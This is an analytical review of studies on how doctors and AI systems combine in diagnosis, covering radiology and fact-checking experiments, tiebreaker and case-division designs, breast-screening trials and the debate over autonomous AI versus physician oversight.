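Neither lack of effort nor ignorance of the tool seems enough to explain the shortfall in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the results. Before they began, all the radiologists learned how the AI had performed against other radiologists, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% thought afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. In the age-guessing experiment, about half of the participants received the AI's accuracy figures, and they revised their estimates in much the same way as those who didn't.

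Radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and this made them more accurate. That does not fit the explanation that fear of liability makes them willing to raise a probability on the AI's advice but not to lower it.

Overconfidence is a better-supported explanation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. This makes sense, since people who overestimate their accuracy will see too little reason to defer to the AI. But the finding is a correlation, so it does not show that correcting people's view of themselves would make them use AI better.

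People may also judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. It also cites work that found greater reliance on algorithms, and describes the question as unsettled. If doctors do judge machines more harshly, one memorable mistake could make them much less likely to follow a good tool's advice.

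Anchoring, poor prompting and time pressure are also common explanations, but these experiments were not designed to isolate them. Anchoring would mean that doctors stick to an answer they have already given. In the chest X-ray experiment, 159 of the 227 radiologists never saw the same patient twice, so they had no recorded answer to stick to. The researchers also found no sign that the order of the readings affected accuracy. Radiologists could still have anchored on a private first impression.

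Poor prompting could explain part of the gap in trials with chatbots, particularly the 2023 diagnostic trial. But the physicians who used GPT-5.4 left out appropriate suggestions they had already received, and a better prompt would not have prevented that. Poor prompting also cannot explain the results in radiology, because the radiologists saw the AI's estimates without having to write a prompt.

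Time pressure is harder to assess. The AI failed to help the radiologists even though they had no explicit time limit. They took 2.8 minutes per patient on average. A doctor with a full waiting room may have less time to check the AI's advice, and could either accept more of it or ignore it altogether. Researchers could find out which by randomly assigning doctors to different time limits, with and without AI.

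## Which ways of combining doctor and AI work better?

People and AI have usually done better when they judge cases separately or take different cases than when the person sees the AI's advice and decides whether to follow it. But most of the direct comparisons come from outside medicine, and the one that includes doctors reanalyses old data. Doctors may also get more from ordinary advice if the AI sets out its reasoning, or if they learn how to describe a case to it. However, in the studies of these two approaches that also tested the model alone, it scored higher than the doctors it was helping.

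### An AI that compares two opinions

In the 2023 diagnostic trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored hardly any better than physicians without it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by changing how the physician and the model work together. They gave GPT-4 long instructions, without retraining it, and reused the six cases and marking scheme from the earlier trial.

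The researchers randomly assigned 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, to consult an AI model either before or after answering a case themselves. In the AI-first group, the physician pasted the case into the model and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing an answer. The physician could then ask the model to compare the two opinions. In the doctor-first group, the physician answered the case using ordinary references, then pasted both the case and the answer into the model. The model gave its own diagnoses, followed by a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the model or both, with a short critique of each. The physician could discuss the table with the model and revise the answer.

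Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first, compared with 75% using ordinary references alone. The adjusted gains were 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). GPT-4 alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract but 87% in its results section. The assisted physicians did not score significantly lower than the model, but the model's score is based on only 30 answers, so the trial doesn't show that they matched it.

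It is also unclear whether comparing the opinions caused the gain, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit their design, since unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone both scored about the same as in 2023. However, only 8% of these physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The AI-first group also did at least as well as the doctor-first group, even though the comparison was optional for the AI-first group, so seeing a good list of diagnoses may have mattered more than comparing opinions.

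The 75% baseline comes from the doctor-first group's answers before they saw the AI, so a second look at the case could explain part of their improvement, but not the AI-first group's advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctor-first group's score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

The model's second opinion was not very independent either. The model was instructed to ignore the physician's answer but seems to have been influenced anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. A hospital could avoid this by having the model answer first and hiding its answer until the doctor has finished.

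### Two separate opinions and a tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. For example, a dermatologist and an AI separately classify a mole in a photograph as harmless or cancerous. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second dermatologist examines the photograph without seeing the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

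If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the tree's accuracy is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The others cover cases where only one of them is right and the tiebreaker agrees with the right one. Two doctors who are each right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time would together be right about 91% of the time.

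Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, four of them on skin cancer or colonoscopy. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

In five of the datasets, the same people worked with and without AI, so the researchers could sort them by their accuracy without AI. The table shows how many points more accurate the tree was than the same people with AI advice.

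| First person's unaided accuracy | Any tiebreaker | Weak tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

With a weak tiebreaker, everyone did worse than they would have with ordinary AI advice, and middle and high performers lost the most. A hospital using this method should therefore have its best doctors break the ties. The tree needed a tiebreaker in about a third of cases on average, ranging from 22% to 49% depending on the dataset.

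This extra work makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because the tree uses a second person and the AI-advice condition does not. Some of the gain may come simply from asking another human. A fairer test would give the AI-advice group a second opinion in the same share of cases.

The tree's advantage comes from cases where the AI is right. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people with AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers supported it 47% of the time. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. On the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice, which would be a serious drawback if those cases included the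 most dangerous diseases.

The tree can also beat the AI alone if the people are accurate enough. Under the formula, doctors who are right 80% of the time would improve on an AI that is right less than about 94% of the time. For doctors who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. The real limits are probably lower, because people and AI often find the same cases hard. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so adding human votes could only lower the accuracy.

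The breast-screening trial ScreenTrustCAD tested a similar idea with radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and a consensus conference discussed examinations with a high AI risk score even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (1.00 to 1.09), while AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

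A radiologist and the AI together therefore found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone. However, adding any reader who can flag an examination tends to increase the number of cancers found and usually also increases false alarms, which these figures don't include.

### Explanations that doctors can check

A good explanation might help doctors judge the AI's advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

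| GPT-4's advice | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

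(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the model's mistakes. The comparison with the list of five diagnoses is consistent with this, since radiologists followed the list far more often than the step-by-step reasoning when the first diagnosis was wrong. But when the diagnosis and any explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time whether it came with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation, which doesn't fit the conclusion.

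Some of the gain must have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, but a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured it. The gain over no AI also shrank to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1) after the researchers adjusted for time spent and the length of the advice and answers.

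The poor result for the list of five is concerning because many diagnostic tools produce such a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. The radiologists also had to choose a single diagnosis, so a list may have helped them less than it would in trials that accept three answers.

GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists. The results may also not apply to other kinds of explanation. In the skin cancer data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, dermatologists who saw an explanation with the AI's verdict did no better than those who saw only the verdict, while the tree was about 3 points more accurate.

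### Ten minutes of training

Training can help doctors get better advice from AI. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* (Kim, Schramm et al., 2025) tested nine radiology residents in Munich with less than six months' experience of brain imaging. Each resident diagnosed 30 difficult brain MRI cases, with arrows marking the abnormality, and could name three possible diagnoses per case. They used ordinary web search for ten cases, an AI search engine running on GPT-4 Turbo for ten more, and the same AI search engine after a short tutorial for the last ten.

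In the tutorial, which took no more than ten minutes, residents were told to describe the abnormality in detail, especially its exact location, and to include only the relevant parts of the patient's history. They were also warned against terms that could bias the AI's reply, such as "juxtacortical", which describes a location in the brain but is closely associated with multiple sclerosis. Residents also received a template for requesting the three most likely diagnoses in a table, with an explanation for each.

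They included the right diagnosis 32.2% of the time with web search, 44.8% with the AI before the tutorial and 62.5% after it. The tutorial changed how they used the AI. About two thirds of their queries before it were strings of keywords, as if for a search engine, while 95% afterwards were full instructions.

The true effect of the tutorial may be smaller than 18 points, because all nine residents went through the three stages in the same order and had more practice with the tool and this kind of case by the last session. The researchers rotated the sets of cases between the stages, so easier cases don't explain the improvement. They did not test the model alone. The study also can't show how much of the gain came from the template, which a hospital could build into the software without training anyone.

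Better prompts also don't remove the need for expertise. Some residents struggled to describe what they saw, and 5.8% of queries contained a mistake such as the wrong location. The share of queries that produced false medical statements was about the same before and after the tutorial (4.6% and 5.7%), while the share of answers given with high confidence rose from 31% to 54%. The tutorial taught residents how to write prompts, but it's unclear whether it made them any better at rejecting wrong replies. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

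### Dividing the cases

A person and an AI can also split the cases between them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to do this for fact-checking. In their first experiment, 1,501 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could see GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were in fact true.

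People did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. When the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, its verdict is right 90% of the time. People who saw estimates this confident were right less often than the AI because they sometimes overruled it. When the estimate is 50%, the AI's verdict is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time.

The obvious rule is to let the AI decide outside this range and people decide within it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this rule in a second experiment with about 2,000 new participants.

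| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was 1.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone, a small but statistically significant gain, and 2.6 points more accurate than giving people AI assistance on every statement. Nearly all the benefit came from the division itself, since showing people the AI's estimate for their share of the statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

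The advantage is likely to shrink as models improve. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, with web access. They predicted 86.4% accuracy for the model alone, 86.7% with the best division and 83.0% for people assisted on every statement. With that best division, people would still decide 13.9% of the statements but would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points over the model alone. These predictions assume that people respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

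Even that 0.3-point gain is doubtful, because when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Doctors may still have more to contribute than laypeople checking trivia, because they can examine the patient and often know things the AI doesn't.

### Breast screening

The largest tests of dividing work between doctors and AI are in breast screening, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Mammograms with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two, who could also see the AI's findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to one radiologist.

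*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and that radiologists had 44.2% fewer readings to do. But a single reader might miss dangerous cancers, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers that screening had missed and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

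There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, which makes it much stronger evidence than any of the trials with written cases.

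AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but lowered interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help show how much women gain from finding them.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared anyone by itself. Its lead author, Jessie Gommers, argued that the results could justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workloads, AJMC reported. The trial can't separate the benefit of using AI to sort the mammograms from that of showing radiologists the AI's findings. A Korean study described in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* suggests that the findings alone can help. In a programme with one radiologist per mammogram, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to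 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support.

A Spanish trial by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further by letting AI clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist involved. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial compared this strategy with standard reading by two radiologists, using the mammograms of the same 31,301 women for both, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the trial's abstract, published by France's Institut national du cancer. Cancer detection also increased, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

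Radiologists also found more cancers with AI in routine screening. The *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* review reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of the improvement.

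### Has any design beaten the AI alone?

Dividing the cases produced the clearest win over the AI alone, but the win was narrow and came in fact-checking, with a 2024 model. The tiebreaker method also beat the AI on some datasets.

| Design | What it asks of people | Result against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI compares the opinions | Answer the case and decide which of the AI's points to accept | 82% to 85%, against 87% to 90% |
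| Tiebreaker | Answer without AI, with a second person for about a third of cases | Ahead in some datasets and behind in others |
| Step-by-step explanation | Check the AI's reasoning | Behind |
| Prompting tutorial | Describe the case accurately and judge the reply | Not tested |
| Dividing the cases | Decide only the cases where the AI is unsure | 74.9%, against 73.3% |
| MASAI screening | Read every mammogram, most of them once | Not tested |

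Much of the loss in ordinary teams comes from people failing to recognise good advice. The designs that performed better don't depend on this ability. However, a doctor acting as a tiebreaker has to be good at the task unaided, so that design would work less well if regular work with AI eroded doctors' own skills.

Dividing the cases requires an AI whose confidence is reliable. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's estimates because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers. A hospital would need a large set of cases with confirmed diagnoses, and would have to repeat the adjustment when its patients or software changed. It would also have to check the model separately for different groups of patients, because under this design no doctor would see the patients that a biased model got confidently wrong.

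## Who should do the reasoning: the expert, the non-expert or the AI alone?

The answer probably depends on the task, and for most tasks nobody has done the study that would settle it. AI alone now outscores doctors on many written and simulated cases, but researchers have hardly tested it alone on real patients. Some authors want AI to make certain decisions without a doctor, while the main professional bodies want physicians to keep making them with AI's support. Other authors would give doctors and AI separate jobs, or give AI first to clinicians who have no specialist to ask.

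### The argument for AI alone

The boldest case for letting AI work alone is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026. In it, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do such work by itself in some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

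They also argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will make care worse. They rely on the review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, and on the 2023 trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who were using it. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

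They give two reasons why doctors would spoil good advice. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) cites their finding that this aversion appears in 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The other reason is deskilling, but the only direct evidence for it in medicine is still one observational study.

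Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This is hard to reconcile with the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in which the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists but did not improve their average accuracy. The exception fits breast screening better, since one radiologist plus AI found somewhat more cancers than AI alone in the ScreenTrustCAD trial.

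Two of the four authors stand to gain if their view prevails. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to look closely at how they chose their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. According to epocrates, they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on GPT-4's result from 2023.

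This is less inconsistent than it looks. If an old model already beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure is little evidence about newer ones. But this argument doesn't apply to their claim about teams, because most of the 106 experiments tested simple classifiers that gave a verdict without reasons. People may well work differently with a model that can explain its answers and respond to questions.

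### Does a doctor make a better AI worse?

A doctor who checks an AI's answers will correct some errors and overrule some answers that were right. Emanuel made this point in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic supports him, because such an AI makes ten errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects half of them does more harm than good if they also wrongly overrule more than five of the 9,990 right answers. Hardly anyone is careful enough to stay below that rate, which is about one in 2,000.

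But no system comes close to 99.9% on difficult diagnoses. The best recent result, from a Microsoft system, is 83%. At that accuracy, the AI makes 1,700 errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects half of them can wrongly overrule one in ten of the AI's right answers without making the team less accurate than the AI alone. If the doctor can correct only a tenth of the errors, which may be more realistic for a generalist facing rare diseases, the limit is about one in 50.

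A checker who knows much less than the AI can easily lower its accuracy, while one who knows about as much can raise it. But accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each error does. A doctor who stops one fatal prescription and needlessly changes five acceptable acne creams has improved care, even though the AI's score is lower.

The review of 52 studies gives Emanuel and colleagues' argument less support than it needs. If physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, the physicians may have added nothing to its accuracy, but this would not show that they reduced it. A hospital that wanted a doctor involved for other reasons could accept that result.

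Chess, which has been suggested as a possible model, also gives evidence for both sides. According to Medical Economics, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, an unaided person last beat a computer in 2005, and by 2017 the computer alone was better than the best teams of person and computer. On this account, teams apparently stayed ahead for some years after computers became the stronger players, so a team doesn't have to fall behind as soon as its AI overtakes its human. But chess differs from medicine because both players can see the whole board, while in a clinic somebody first has to gather the facts, such as that the patient's headache came on suddenly.

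### How well does AI do by itself?

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, provides the strongest evidence that AI can also gather information. It uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinical experts who jointly decide what to do next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes its test, which turns 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI taking the test chooses which questions to ask, which investigations to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. This removes one of the main weaknesses of ordinary vignettes.

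In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 experienced generalists. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues, which doctors would normally consult on a strange case. Emanuel and colleagues cite this version's finding that the system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians.

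The version published in Science in October 2026 partly answers the objection. The table shows that version's results, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), alongside two other comparisons that Emanuel and colleagues cite.

| Cases and measure | AI alone | Physicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases, correct diagnosis | MAI-DxO, 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
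| Emergency department cases, correct diagnosis | MAI-DxO, 80% | 47% |
| 377 complex cases, correct diagnosis ranked first | OpenAI's o3, 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| 159 simulated consultations, appropriate treatment | Google's AMIE, 90% | 37% |

With references, the physicians' score rose from 22% to 36%, so Microsoft's system scored a little over twice as high as they did instead of almost four times. The remaining gap of 47 points is very large. More reading time probably wouldn't close it, but consulting other doctors might. Microsoft compared its system with physicians working alone, whereas a generalist with a baffling patient would usually call a specialist. Nobody has yet run this test against a team of specialists.

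The journal's cases are also unusual because every patient is hard to diagnose. A system can score well on them even if it suggests rare diseases too readily, which would lead to needless scans and biopsies for patients with ordinary complaints. The emergency cases are more typical, and the gap on those was 33 points. Microsoft also estimated the cost of the tests each system ordered. A version designed to save money diagnosed 81% of the complex cases correctly at less than half the cost of the systems it was compared with. These costs come from a simulation, though, which doesn't capture the harm needless tests can do to real patients.

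AMIE, a conversational system from Google, did well in simulated consultations with actors playing patients. Physicians who judged the conversations rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases and for taking a medical history in 85%, compared with 50% on both for primary care physicians. Some of AMIE's lead probably comes from the text-chat format, which suits a system that writes long, polite replies in seconds but not doctors, who normally listen to a patient's voice and watch them walk in. *Beyond autonomy*, an article that argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, points out that AMIE also had unlimited time and no clinical responsibility.

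Google has since tried a chatbot with 98 real patients, but a physician followed every conversation. Among the studies in the JAMA article, a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes comes closest to real delegation. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56. The AI may not have reasoned any better than the physicians, but it could presumably talk to patients far more often than a clinic can, which is a good reason to use it regardless of which reasons better.

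The evidence against AI alone comes from a study published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026 by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They gave 21 general-purpose models 29 cases based on the professional edition of the Merck Manual, a medical reference, and revealed the information in stages. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reports that the models were wrong 80% of the time when they had to reason from the little information given at first, but did well once they had nearly all of it. The researchers conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down, whereas language models "collapse prematurely into single answers".

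The 80% failure rate is hard to interpret because the newspaper gives no score for doctors on the same cases. A differential diagnosis is also harder to mark than a final one, since doctors can reasonably disagree about what belongs on the list. In another study, o1-preview did better than doctors with the limited information in emergency triage records. That test included 76 patients, according to M3 Global Research.

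The results may conflict partly because the 29 cases tested ordinary chatbots, while MAI-DxO adds a procedure that makes a model keep asking questions and revising its hypotheses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that this procedure raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. If so, developers can reduce a model's tendency to jump to conclusions by changing how it works through a case. That tendency is still a good reason not to let an unmodified chatbot make the first decision about a patient.

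Even researchers whose models outperformed doctors are cautious about removing the doctor. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the team that tested o1-preview stresses that the results don't mean AI is ready to practise alone. Peter Brodeur, a member of the team, notes that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient.

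Experiments can underrate AI too. Emanuel and colleagues complain that researchers often test models without the instructions a hospital would add, and most studies appear after the model they tested is out of date. The best current systems would therefore probably do better than those in the table. The larger problem would remain, because better scores on simulated patients don't show how AI affects real ones.

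Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that would begin to fill this gap. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The test will concern triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). As described, the study has no group of physicians who see the AI's assessment before making their own, so it can't test whether doctors using the AI do worse than the AI alone.

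### The argument for keeping the physician in charge

The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that its role is to assist. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". In a book on AI in health care, Robert Wachter predicts that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

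In August 2026 the AMA published a framework on the physician's role. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the framework describes physicians' main duties, including human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of the technology, as stable even as individual tasks change. The AMA represents physicians, whose work and income are at stake, so like the Khoslas it has an interest in the outcome.

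John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made the case to Axios by asking whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency department. Most people would say no, but the example combines two jobs, physical care and diagnosis. A language model can't take blood, run an electrocardiogram or give drugs. The example doesn't show whether a doctor or an AI should decide if the results mean a heart attack.

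A better argument for the physician is that much of the necessary information isn't in any record until someone collects it. A doctor can press on an abdomen, notice that a patient looks frightened when her husband answers for her, or call the pharmacy. The doctor can then reject an AI's advice for a reason the AI could not have known. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists benefited from the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. This advantage lasts only until the doctor enters the findings, because the AI can then reason from them too.

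On written management cases, o1 far outscored doctors with conventional resources, and AMIE beat primary care physicians by an even wider margin on treatment than on history-taking. These results don't support the view of Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies how doctors make decisions, that humans have the advantage in treatment. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), he argues that diagnosis is largely pattern recognition, while managing a patient means setting priorities under uncertainty.

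In those cases, though, the patient's wishes are already written down, or an actor plays the patient from a script. Real patients often don't know what they want until they've talked it over. Someone choosing between an operation and a year of scans may need to hear what recovery is like, change their mind and ask again. AI might handle that conversation well, so it may not require a doctor, but few of the studies in this debate have measured it. Until more do, Parsons's claim is better read as pointing to a gap in the evidence than as a finding in favour of doctors.

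The other main argument for a physician is accountability. A doctor can lose their licence, face a lawsuit and explain to a family what went wrong. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine. He also concedes that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack disables the computers.

Making someone accountable for a decision doesn't make them good at checking it. A physician who signs off 200 AI prescriptions a day, for diseases the AI handles better, can be sued for a mistake but may do little to protect the patient from one. A company or hospital could be held accountable instead, as they are for other equipment. If the physician's review is meant to keep patients safe, the physician needs enough time and knowledge to catch errors, and somebody should measure whether they do.

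Current practice is closer to the professional bodies' view than to the JAMA article's. In a March 2026 AMA survey, 39% of physicians who use AI used it to summarise research or standards of care, 30% for treatment plans and 17% for help with diagnosis, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

### Separate jobs for doctors and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed in 2025 that radiologists and AI stop working on the same task at the same time. In one arrangement, AI gathers the relevant history from the patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. In another, the radiologist reads the scan first and AI then drafts the report. In a third, the hospital assigns some scans to AI alone, some to radiologists alone, and the rest to both.

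This proposal is appealing because it relies less on doctors' judgement about when to trust AI, which failed in many of the experiments. The best evidence for it comes from dividing cases between people and AI. Dividing them by confidence beat AI alone in fact-checking, and in the Swedish MASAI trial AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist. There is less evidence for splitting a single case into steps. A radiologist who reads a scan after AI has summarised the history will miss whatever the summary leaves out, much as breast-screening readers missed cancers that the software had not marked.

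Separating the roles also doesn't settle who should have which job. If AI is right more often on every kind of case, dividing the cases doesn't improve accuracy, and the proposal becomes the argument for AI alone. If doctors remain better on a recognisable minority of cases, the proposal is to give them those cases, but recognising them beforehand is hard. The fact-checking experiments also suggest that this minority may shrink until dividing the cases has almost no benefit.

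Topol thinks medicine hasn't reached the point of handing over to AI. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026), he describes better reading of medical images as AI's most important contribution so far, and he hopes AI will next take over clerical work and give doctors more time with patients. Southwick reports that Topol said the JAMA article's claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not come from real-world medicine.

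### Where there is no specialist to ask

AI may do the most good where clinicians have limited training and nobody to consult. Penda Health in Nairobi, for example, has given its clinical officers an AI tool that checks their notes. The relevant comparison there is between clinical officers with and without AI, and in both of Penda's studies those with it made better decisions.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites the second Penda trial to argue against the JAMA article. He argues that hospitals have learned over decades that doing better on a measurable step, such as documenting a diagnosis or following a guideline, doesn't always make patients healthier. In the trial, AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but not the main outcome, treatment failure. Ranji wants comparisons of real care that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before anyone replaces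 clinicians with AI.

His general point is right and applies to nearly every study in the table above, but the trial is weaker evidence for it than he suggests. The trial's estimate was too uncertain to rule out a useful benefit, and because it tested clinicians with AI, it can't show how AI would have done alone.

Non-specialists may have the most to gain from an AI's knowledge, but they are also the least able to correct its mistakes. On a purely intellectual task, the argument for giving them AI therefore tends to support letting the AI decide. In Nairobi, a panel judged most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow a red alert unjustified. But the officers also did things the AI could not, such as hearing an abnormal sound in an infant's heart. It might make sense to have the officer examine and treat the patient, but require a call to a senior colleague before anyone overrides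 a serious warning. Neither Penda trial tested such a rule.

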